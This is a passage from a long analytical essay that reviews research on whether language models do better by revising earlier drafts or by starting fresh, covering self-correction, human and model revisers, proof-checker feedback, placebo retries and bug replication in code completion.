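Adnan and Kuhn tried this with nine models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, restarting either when effectiveness had halved or when it had fallen by 80%. Seven models improved with both restart points. With the earlier restart, the share of tasks solved rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, and from 54.3% to 62.8% for Mistral's instruction-following model. Models that already did well had less room to improve, and Phi-4 14B went from 93.3%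 to 96.3% at best. Codestral 22B and Devstral 24B each solved one fewer task with the earlier restart but improved with the later one.

The decay curve is poor evidence that old attempts do harm. Independent attempts also bring diminishing returns, because the easy tasks are solved first and the hard ones remain. The gains from restarting are better evidence, but the researchers measured them on the same tasks they had used to fit the decay rates. They also compared restarts only with uninterrupted debugging, so six independent attempts or a restart at an arbitrary point might have done as well.

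A later paper, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) by Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, describes a method that starts a new attempt when revision stops changing the answer. The model revises without randomness, so once a revision exactly reproduces its input, all further revisions would do the same. The method then keeps that answer as one vote and discards the chain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older mathematics model, 49% of first revisions changed nothing, and revision raised the accuracy of individual answers by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

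Replacing exhausted chains with new attempts raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 81.5% to 84.6%, matching plain majority voting with the same computation. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the method matched voting on three and trailed it on two, by up to 7.3 points. Its advantage was speed, with a median of 78.5 seconds per question in one test, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting.

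A fresh start requires removing the conversation history. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined conversations in which pressure from a user had biased a model's later answers. Verbal resets, such as a retraction by the user, restored the model's normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Deleting or truncating the history restored it in all 14. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11, and may suit an operator who needs to keep some of the information from a long conversation.

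### Where the earlier attempt helped

Some comparisons with equal computation have favoured revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat voting among independent answers with GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 models. Two of these model families did badly in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, but those tests used only wrong drafts, whereas a chain of refinements also passes on right ones. Training can also shift results towards revision. *PAG* (2025) trained models to correct themselves, and with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, one round of correction gave better results on MATH500 than independent answers that took four times the computation.

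The most direct challenge comes from repairs to real software, where a fresh start should do best because every earlier attempt was a known failure. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 75 bugs from Python projects. The model could inspect files, edit code and run tests in up to eight steps. After each of its 181 failures, the researchers restored the original code and let it try again. It fixed the bug in 29.8% of cases when it received only the original prompt and in 39.2% when it also saw a transcript of the failed attempt. For the larger GPT-5.4, which failed only 85 times, the transcript raised the success rate from 43.5% to 54.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are the opposite of what contextual drag would predict.

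The transcript seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to act. Without it, 30.9% of GPT-5.4 mini's retries ended before the agent had edited any Python file, compared with 13.8% with it. Among retries that edited a file that needed repair, the success rates were almost equal, at 44.3% and 46.4%. An agent with more than eight steps might give up less often, and the transcript would then help less. Ye and colleagues also ran each project's full set of tests. Of the 71 successful repairs made with the transcript, 11 failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 made without it. If only repairs without such failures are counted, the transcript's advantage shrinks to 5 points.

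A transcript of this kind also differs from a wrong answer to a mathematics problem because it contains the output of commands and tests, which can give the agent information about the bug that was not in the original prompt. Even so, Ye and colleagues found that what the agent was shown mattered less than which failure it was retrying. They retried each of the 181 failures in five ways, one without any record of the failure and four with different records. In 63 cases, none of the five worked.

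## The case that only outside information improves an answer

Neither revising nor starting fresh gives a model new information about its task. Supporters of the third position think this matters more than the choice between the two, and that the effort should go into finding a check, such as a test, a proof checker, a retrieved document or a person who knows the answer.

A timesheet from the night the clocks went back would be enough to expose the error in the nurses' program. It would help a programmer starting fresh as much as one revising the draft.

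The argument has a mathematical version. A model produces a draft from the task, its training and some random choices. The random choices carry no information about the right answer, so the draft contains nothing about it beyond what the task and the training already supply. If *Y* is the right answer and *H*(*Y* | …) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains given whatever follows the bar, then for a model reviewing its own draft

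*H*(*Y* | task, training, draft) = *H*(*Y* | task, training).

This describes an ideal reviser, who has already drawn every possible conclusion from the task. Real revisers haven't done so, and a second look can help them by adding computation, even if it adds no information. The high school students in Tversky and Kahneman's test, for example, had all the information they needed and lacked only the time to multiply. The equation can also fail if another person or model wrote the draft, because that writer may know things the reviser doesn't.

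### The early evidence

The best-known statement of this view is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again without any outside feedback. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%, but on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model into picking another option.

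Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same questions. Huang and colleagues pointed out that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so replacing only the wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options would correct half of them in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

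Huang and colleagues also re-examined the Self-Refine task of writing text that contains 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly state that all the words were required, whereas the feedback step identified the missing ones. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% without revising, compared with 61.1% for the original prompt followed by revision. Revising the better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

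These models are long out of date, and the results depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was prompted to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 58.0% when it was prompted to verify the answer.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone, but good evidence that models can do so with dependable outside feedback or after large-scale training. They also asked for fairer comparisons, since some methods searched the web only during revision, when a search before the first draft might have helped just as much. Test results differ from web searches because a program must be written before it can be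 tested.

Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. They included the Game of 24 because it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24. Later tests by Cheng and colleagues partly support this exception. Qwen3-32B repaired many wrong drafts in that game, but it did far better without a draft.

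Cai and colleagues now describe the negative results as findings about particular models, prompts and tasks, not as proof of a general inability. Tie and colleagues, who found gains even from several methods without outside help, also tested Reflexion with and without external tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the average score across models fell from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and rose to 88.0% with them. On GSM8K, it fell from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools and rose to 89.9% with them. But Reflexion was built to use outside feedback, and Tie and colleagues think weaker models got stuck without it, so the version without tools is probably a poor test of unaided revision.

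### People and models given the same second look

None of these studies shows whether people would do better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues gave people and models the same two-pass task. In the first pass, each answered from the task alone. In the second, each saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation of it, and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was sometimes the reviser's own, sometimes another person's and sometimes another model's, whether the reviser was a person or a model.

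There were three tasks. The first was to rate the sentiment of 908 film reviews from 1 to 10. The second used 709 mathematics questions, each with a selected answer that could be wrong, and the reviser had to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The human revisers were non-expert crowdworkers in India, about 10 to 15 for each task. The table gives the main results before and after revision. Film ratings are scored by mean squared error, the average squared difference from the true ratings, so lower is better.

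| Reviser | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
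| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

Every model's errors on film ratings grew, by between 5.1% (Mistral Large) and 29.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while people's errors shrank by 17.8% on average. On the mathematics questions, the models' scores barely changed, while people's scores rose by five percentage points, or 6.0% of their first score.

People had more room to improve on film ratings because they began with larger errors than any model. Even after revising, people on average beat only one model's first attempt. But the top three annotators started with an error of 1.602, about level with Claude, and reduced it to 1.205, so a poor start doesn't fully explain people's improvement.

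People changed answers less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. In mathematics, at least, the models didn't change answers at random. They were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. That can still be too little to improve accuracy. A model that gets 80% of questions right has four right answers for every wrong one, so if it is three times as likely to change a wrong answer, it still changes more right answers than wrong ones. Changing a wrong answer may also just produce a different wrong answer.

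When people revised others' work, they improved it or left it no worse overall in nearly every combination, even when the models' answers were better than their own. Models made each other's film ratings worse in almost every pairing. They mostly improved people's film ratings, but those were already less accurate. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest of the five, improved answers from most sources.

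To put the tasks on one scale, Tao and colleagues calculated an "information gain" in bits. For questions with one right answer, it is

Δ*I* = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of ten runs that give the right answer before and after revision. If the share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the gain is −1 bit. For film ratings it is ½ log₂(*E*₁/*E*₂), where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the mean squared errors before and after. The figures in the table work out at −0.18 bits for Claude and +0.14 for people.

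Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure only restates accuracy and squared error and is not separate evidence. Their estimates also don't quite match their formal definition, because they define the measure as a mutual information, which can never be negative, and the estimates often are. A negative value therefore means that the answers got worse, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why.

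### Drift towards default answers

As an explanation, Tao and colleagues propose that models fall back on default answers. Suppose a reviewer loved a film and gave it 10, and a model's first rating is 9. If the model rarely gives extreme ratings, it may lower the rating to 7 when it looks again without new evidence, moving further from the reviewer's score.

Drift is almost the reverse of anchoring. Anchoring keeps a reviser too close to a bad draft, which lowers *r*, the chance of repairing a wrong answer, whereas drift leads it to abandon a good draft, which lowers *k*, the chance of keeping a right one. Hiding the draft would help with anchoring, but the obvious remedy for drift is to change the draft only for a specific reason.

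To look for drift, Tao and colleagues represented each written explanation as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For each mathematics question, they averaged the points for explanations a model had written without seeing its first answer. All five models' revised explanations were closer to this average than their first ones. People's revised explanations were slightly further from their own average than their first ones were.

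I find this weak support for the account of the film ratings.

Tao and colleagues measured drift on the mathematics questions, where revision did little harm, but not on the film ratings, where it did harm. A model's first rating is one of many it might give without a draft, and moving it towards their average should make it more accurate, because averaging cancels random errors. If drift towards a default makes film ratings worse, that default would have to be something broader, such as the model's usual rating for any film. Tao and colleagues accept that other mechanisms, including anchoring, could have produced the same results.

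The wording of the prompt also contributed to the harm. The researchers presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. When they instead told models to change a film rating only after finding a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

A further test compared revising with rating the films again without the draft, ten times each. All five models did worse when they could see the draft. Claude's error was 2.048 with it and 1.592 without. The choice between revising and restarting can therefore matter a good deal even when neither uses outside information. On the mathematics questions, revising was no better than a fresh attempt for any model. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly on any task, but in their results for the questions about events, Claude scored 54.8% when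 revising and 53.0% when starting again (p = 0.002).

An appendix repeats the mathematics test with two newer models. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The appendix does not test them on rating films, so it is unknown whether newer models still make good ratings worse.

### Revising against a proof checker

If the third position is right, revision should work much better when a computer can identify what is wrong. Proofs in Lean are a good test of this, because Lean's checker reports the errors in a failed proof.

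In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Lean proofs and correct them using the checker's messages. With 32 tries per problem, two rounds of correction raised its success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 88.1% to 90.4%. On the harder PutnamBench, correction raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 57 out of 644. However, each try with correction can involve three proofs, and 128 independent proofs did as well on MiniF2F (90.5%).

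The case for revision got stronger when the researchers allowed five rounds of correction and a longer context. The model then solved 92.7% of the MiniF2F problems with 32 tries per problem, or at most 192 proofs. Without revision, it solved 91.0% with 256 independent proofs per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. Removing the error messages lowered the success rate significantly, so the model benefited from what the checker reported, not only from extra attempts.

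*OProver* (2026) describes a similar system and compares deep revision with many fresh starts at a fixed total budget. On most sets of problems, performance kept rising as the researchers spent the budget on longer chains, up to 16 rounds. On PutnamBench it peaked at around eight rounds, apparently because a few long chains are less likely to produce a success when each one will probably fail. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, also found that repeated revision was cheaper and needed fewer samples than independent attempts. They used general-purpose frontier models that could search a library of known results.

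A checker's feedback doesn't guarantee that revising will beat starting fresh, though. In the experiment by Li and Li, Qwen solved 18 problems when shown only its failed proof and 40 when also shown the error message. An error message from a different problem brought the total to only 26 or 27, so the content of the right message helped. But Qwen solved slightly more problems when shown neither the proof nor the message. The message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover, perhaps because it flagged names that had changed since the model's training. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* likewise found no benefit from test output for small code models.

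A checker identifies the drafts that are already right, which helps whether the rest are revised or started fresh. It may also provide information that helps a reviser fix the rest, and only this second function favours revision. In the earlier invented example with *a* = 0.6, revising everything succeeded with probability 0.63, and using a perfect check to start only the failures fresh raised that to 0.72. Revising only the failures gives *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* = 0.66. In that example, the choice between revising the failures and starting them fresh matters more than the check, unless the error messages raise *r* above *p0*, as they seem to have done for Lin and colleagues.

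### Improvement without outside information

People in the study by Tao and colleagues improved on all three tasks when they took a second look, even though they had no tests or reference books. This result is a problem for the third position, which holds that a second look can't help without new information.

Some of the annotators may have had new information. When Tao and colleagues calculated agreement in the second pass, they pooled annotators' revisions of their own answers with revisions of other people's. If the averages in the table also combine the two, part of the improvement came from people who had seen a colleague's judgement.

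Simple averaging could also account for much of it. A person who first rates a review 8, leans towards 6 on rereading it and settles on 7 has combined two readings of the same text. If both readings have mean squared error *m* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the average has error

*m*(1 + *ρ*)/2.

A correlation of 0.64 would be enough to produce the whole 17.8% improvement. A model whose second reading closely repeats its first has much less to gain this way. People may also have learned from the other reviews they rated between the two passes, but models answering each prompt separately could not.

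Models can also improve their answers without outside information. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models write, check and revise proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without web search, code or other tools. The model first wrote a solution and tried to improve it. Then, with a different prompt, it graded the solution, listing errors and gaps without fixing them. It revised the solution using this list, and the cycle repeated until the solution passed five gradings or the researchers gave up on it.

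Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. In an independent evaluation, where the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one they judged best, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't correct their own reasoning, at least for models from 2025 and later.

Huang and Yang attribute part of the improvement to extra computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query and nearly always ran out on the first attempt, so the second pass let it continue unfinished work. They also observed that the grader seldom missed a critical error, though they didn't measure how often. They repeated the whole procedure on a problem when necessary and did not match its total computation to that of the 32 solutions. Fresh attempts with the same budget and the same strict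 grader might have narrowed the gap.

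## How much of the harm comes from the draft's content

To isolate the effect of what a draft says, researchers have to change the draft and keep everything else the same. Comparing scores before and after revision isn't enough, because the score can change for other reasons. If a strong model revises a weak model's answers and the score rises, the strong model may have solved the questions itself. If the score falls, the request for a review may be responsible, as it partly was for the film ratings that Tao and colleagues studied. And when a model retries questions it got wrong, some retries would succeed whatever it was shown.

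### Replacing the draft with an empty one

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, did this with pairs of models, one writing drafts and the other revising them. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

- *x*₁: The first model answers the question. Its answer is the draft.
- *x*₂: The reviser sees the question and the draft, with instructions to identify errors and then give its own best answer.
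- *x*₃: The reviser answers the question without a draft, using the same prompt as the first model.
- *x*₄: The reviser follows the review instructions, but the draft is empty.

An empty draft has the form of a real one. For a multiple-choice question, it has two stock sentences instead of reasons and an arbitrary letter as the answer. For a programming problem, it is a few lines of valid Python that do nothing, with a comment marking them as a placeholder.

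The gain from revision then splits into three parts:

*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₂ − *x*₄).

*x*₃ and *x*₄ cancel, so the equation holds for any four numbers. The *re-solving effect*, *x*₃ − *x*₁, is how much better the reviser is than the first model at the same task. The *scaffold effect*, *x*₄ − *x*₃, is what the review instructions and the draft-shaped template add. The *content effect*, *x*₂ − *x*₄, is the difference the draft's text makes. It is negative if the reviser does worse with a real draft than with an empty one.

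Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted answers to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5-mini revised them. The drafts scored 61.6% and the revisions 79.3%, a gain of 35 questions. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% when it solved the questions without a draft and 74.7% when it was given only the scaffold. Re-solving therefore accounts for 29 of the 35 questions (14.6 percentage points), so GPT-5-mini would have achieved most of the gain without seeing the draft. The scaffold lost 3 questions (1.5 points), and the draft's content added 9 (4.5 points).

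The content effect here could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini got 16 questions right only with the real draft and 7 only with the empty one (p = 0.095). The empty draft's arbitrary letter was also usually wrong, and if it misled the reviser, the real drafts would look better by comparison. In the second pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revised them. Revision raised the score from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini scored 89.9% alone. The content effect was −3.0 points, again not significant. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the effects for the two pairs were +1.8 and −2.4 points, neither significant.

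### Why programming came out differently

Weak drafts did do harm on LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,054 competitive programming problems. The table gives the percentage solved in each condition.

| Draft writer and reviser | Draft (*x*₁) | Revision (*x*₂) | No draft (*x*₃) | Empty draft (*x*₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |

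The content of the drafts lowered scores by 3.1 points in the first pair and 7.9 in the second, and both effects are statistically significant. The scaffold lowered them by much more, 25.9 and 42.9 points.

A reviser with an empty draft has nothing to keep, so it writes a fresh program. The last two columns therefore show two kinds of fresh start that differ only in the prompt. In the first pair, revision beats one by 22.8 points and loses to the other by 3.1. The result depends on how good the prompt for the fresh start is, as it did in the Self-Refine task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

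Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty program leads the model to finish a complete, working submission, including the parts that read input and print output. Their published counts fit this. With the plain prompt, GPT-5-mini solved 59.8% of the problems that Flash Lite had solved and 62.4% of those it had failed. If GPT-5-mini had been failing because problems were hard, the first figure should be much higher than the second. Many of its failures probably came from the form of the program, so a better-worded request might bring the same gain without a draft. The function's name doesn't seem to matter, since a generic stub without it worked almost as well.

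The same counts make it possible to separate right drafts from wrong ones.

| Reviser | Draft | Problems | Solved with the real draft | Solved with an empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Right | 533 | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Wrong | 521 | 70.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Right | 300 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong | 754 | 69.9% | 80.6% |

In the earlier notation, the first two rows give *k* = 0.968, *p1* = 0.964, *r* = 0.706 and *p0* = 0.774. Nearly all the harm came from wrong drafts, which lowered scores by 7 points with GPT-5-mini and 11 with Gemini 3 Flash. Right drafts barely helped because the revisers could solve those problems without them. The content effect averages over both kinds of draft, so it understates the harm from a wrong one.

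For GPT-5-mini, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Part of this trend must come from the drafts, since Flash Lite solved 69.3% of the easy problems but only 37.1% of the hard ones. In one case that Ning and colleagues describe, the reviser kept the weak program's fragile way of reading the input, which caused more of the trouble than the program's general approach.

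Wrong drafts did no such harm on the GPQA questions. GPT-5-mini corrected 51 of 76 wrong answers with the real draft and got 45 of the same questions right with the empty one. Ning and colleagues argue that a strong reviser can easily replace one answer letter with another, whereas the later lines of a program depend on choices in the earlier ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

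### Strong drafts and weak revisers

Ning and colleagues also swapped the models' roles, so that the weaker model in each pair revised the stronger one's drafts. The content effect then became positive, at 14.6 and 26.8 points for the two pairs on GPQA, and 3.2 and 25.1 points on LiveCodeBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 12.0 points in one pair and a non-significant 2.9 in the other, where the stronger model had answered only 18.0% of the questions correctly.

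A weaker model can benefit from a stronger model's draft and still make it worse. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.9% of the GPQA questions correctly, but only 57.6% were right after GPT-4o-mini revised its answers. That is much better than the 34.3% GPT-4o-mini scored alone, but leaving the answers unchanged would have been best. In programming, the weaker models improved the drafts, from 59.5% to 64.6% in one pair and from 43.7% to 51.6% in the other. However, the stronger models had written those drafts with the plain prompt, and the drafts may have had faults in their form that were easy to fix.

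### A placebo for failed attempts

In a drug trial, a placebo separates the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma applied this idea to models retrying their own failed programs. Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 short Python functions of MBPP+. After a failure, the model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions.

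In blind resampling, the model received only the original task. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. The third condition replaced the notice with the test output, which showed an input on which the program had failed, the expected result and the actual result. The fourth added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the eighth retry, with the number of tokens the model wrote in brackets.

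| Model size | Blind resampling | Bare notice | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9 (63,000) | 68.8 (90,000) | 68.8 (129,000) | 68.8 (345,000) |
| 3B | 77.8 (76,000) | 70.9 (89,000) | 73.5 (84,000) | 74.3 (284,000) |
| 7B | 82.0 (49,000) | 80.2 (59,000) | 81.0 (55,000) | 82.8 (122,000) |

The two smaller models scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower when they saw the failed program with only a notice that it had failed. The largest model scored 1.9 points lower, which could be chance. Replacing the notice with real test output made no significant difference at any size. With reflection, the largest model scored slightly higher than with blind resampling, though not significantly, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

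The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Blind resampling raised this by 18.3 points, more than the apparent 12.2-point gain from repair with test output.

Verma also measured how much each attempt resembled the one before it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were near-identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The blind-resampling range is a useful baseline because a model often writes much the same program twice without seeing a draft. Reflection cut the share of near-identical programs by about a third. Of the three conditions that included the failed program, reflection scored best at the two larger sizes and tied with the others at the smallest.

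A longer prompt could in principle have caused the harm by distracting a small model. Verma tested this by adding two solved programs for other tasks before the first attempt, and found no significant change. But those programs were also correct, so the test changed two things. Li and Li ran a better-controlled test with failed proofs in Lean. When the prompt mentioned an earlier failure without showing it, Qwen solved 33 of 167 problems and DeepSeek-Prover solved 35 of 137. Adding the model's own failed proof reduced these to 18 and 14. When the prompt instead included a failed proof of a different theorem, the models solved 42 and 33. The share of new proofs that copied the model's own failed one fell from 16.6% to 0.6% for Qwen, and to 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover.

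This is good evidence that the harm comes from seeing a failed attempt at the same problem, rather than just any failed proof. The format also did some harm. Qwen solved 45 problems without any mention of an earlier failure, and adding the single sentence about one seems to have reduced that number by 12, though DeepSeek-Prover was unaffected.

Verma's result on test output is less certain. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 290 task-model pairs that had failed all eight earlier attempts. With four new attempts each, blind resampling solved 26 and retries with the failed program solved 8. Adding up to six of the program's actual test failures brought the total back to 26, while adding the same number of generic reminders brought it only to 11, so the content of the test results helped. In a separate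 sample of 60 cases, however, the reminders solved more than the test results did.

Either of two differences might explain the disagreement. İşcan's tasks were harder for the models than Verma's, and İşcan's prompt included the best failed program so far rather than the latest one. Test results gave the reviser no clear advantage over blind resampling in either study, as with the error messages that Li and Li tested.

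The models in Verma's experiment were all small and the tasks were all short functions, so a blind retry discarded little work. The experiment also required tests to identify successful attempts, so its results don't show whether retrying would help with an essay.

### Whether the penalty shrinks as models improve

Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a different model family, and with an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. This gave six configurations. The third column of the table shows the loss, in percentage points of all 378 tasks, from seeing the failed program with a bare notice. The last column is this loss divided by the share of tasks the model failed at first.

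| Model | Solved at first | Loss across all tasks | Loss across failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The better a model's first attempts, the less it lost across all tasks, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Both model families follow the same trend, which suggests that ability matters more than family. Verma's explanation is that a more capable model's failed program is closer to being right, so keeping it does less harm.

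Some of this correlation is built into the measure. A model can lose points only on tasks it failed at first, because it doesn't retry the others. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B retried 80% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B only 29%, so DeepSeek-Coder would lose more overall even if a failed program misled both models equally. When the loss is measured on failed tasks alone, the correlation drops to about 0.59. That loss stays between 14 and 18 points for the four weakest configurations and falls only for the two largest models. For the 7B model, it is about seven tasks out of 110.

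A straight line through the six points reaches zero penalty when a model solves about 85% of tasks on its first attempt, so Verma expects the penalty to vanish not far beyond the 7B model. Ning and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-5-mini solved 87.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems with an empty draft and still lost 7 points when it saw a wrong one. Those drafts came from a weaker model and the problems were harder, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the harm may depend on how good the draft is compared with what the reviser could write. A strong model would then lose little when revising its own near-misses, but could still lose a good deal when revising a weaker model's work.

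### Completing code that already contains a bug

Programming assistants often continue a program from where the programmer stopped. If the existing code contains a mistake, the model is working from something like a flawed draft, except that it can't change that code and isn't told to look for errors.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied this with models that are now very old. They took correct solutions to short Python problems and reversed one operator, such as changing a plus to a minus. They kept only changes that made the original program fail its tests, then cut the program off somewhere after the change and had a model complete it. CodeGen-2B produced a working program in 54.9% of cases when the beginning was correct, 3.1% when it contained the changed operator, and 9.3% when it was removed. In about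 90% of the failures, the model continued as if the operator had not changed.

A score of 3.1% overstates how much the bug misled the model, because once a program has subtracted where it should have added, there may be no sensible way to continue it correctly. When Dinh and colleagues used a second model to rewrite the suspicious line before completion, the success rate rose to 24.9%. When the beginning was correct, the same step lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 49.6%, since steps that repair wrong work usually also spoil some that was right.

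In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and had it write the next line. They counted that line as buggy if its text was closer to the historical bug than to the correction, without running the program. They report that 44% of the buggy lines exactly matched the historical ones, though their figures for the seven models average 37%. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

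The faulty line was never in the models' context, so this result is not evidence that models copy bugs from drafts. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the line from their training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on 16,899 one-line Java bugs by searching a large public collection of code on which their models had trained. For 67% of the bugs, they found neither the bug nor its correction in the collection. Even in those cases, the models reproduced the bug more often than the correction, though they did so most often when the collection contained only the bug.

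Memorisation can therefore be only part of the reason. Programmers originally made these mistakes, and a model that learned from their code may make the same ones unprompted. So a match between an old bug and a new one doesn't prove that the model copied the bug from a draft.

Adapting existing code to a new program is closer to revision, since the model sees the flaw and is free to change it. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies code that is reasonable by itself but wrong for the program it has to fit. In one example, a function combines two status flags by adding them, but the surrounding program needs a bitwise OR, which switches on every flag that either value contains. Addition gives the right result for 1 and 2 but not for 1 and 1. The mistake with clock times in the nurses' program is similar, since subtracting one time from another looks fine until someone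 considers what the care home needs.

GPT-4o kept the plus sign and gave it a probability of essentially 100%. The model chose the right operator when the researchers replaced the plus with a blank or with a minus, which is obviously wrong in a function for combining things.

The same pattern held across the collection of such bugs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 produced working code in 53% to 56% of cases when the flawed code was in place, and in 69% to 72% when blanks replaced it. The models had copied the bug in nearly 60% of a sample of 1,250 failures.

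The blanks also showed the models where to look, which accounts for some of that gap. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues filled the same places with bugs that were wrong even in isolation. The models then did 4 to 6 points better than with the plausible bugs. This difference is smaller, but it is better evidence that a plausible flaw is harder to remove than an obvious one, because both versions contained a mistake and neither marked its position.

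## Whether knowing that a draft is wrong frees the reviser

A reviser given a wrong draft can fail in two ways. It may miss the error, as GPT-4o did when it kept a plus sign that looked reasonable. Or it may notice the error and still follow the draft, like a reviser who patches the nurses' program for the autumn night but keeps storing clock times.

Better error signals help only with the first failure. In the earlier notation, the chance of repairing a wrong draft is roughly

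*r* = *ds*,

where *d* is the chance that the reviser notices the error and *s* is the chance that it then reaches a right answer. This assumes that a reviser who accepts a wrong draft passes on its wrong answer. Even a reviser who notices every error does worse than a fresh start if *s* is below *p0*.

### Drafts that arrive labelled as wrong

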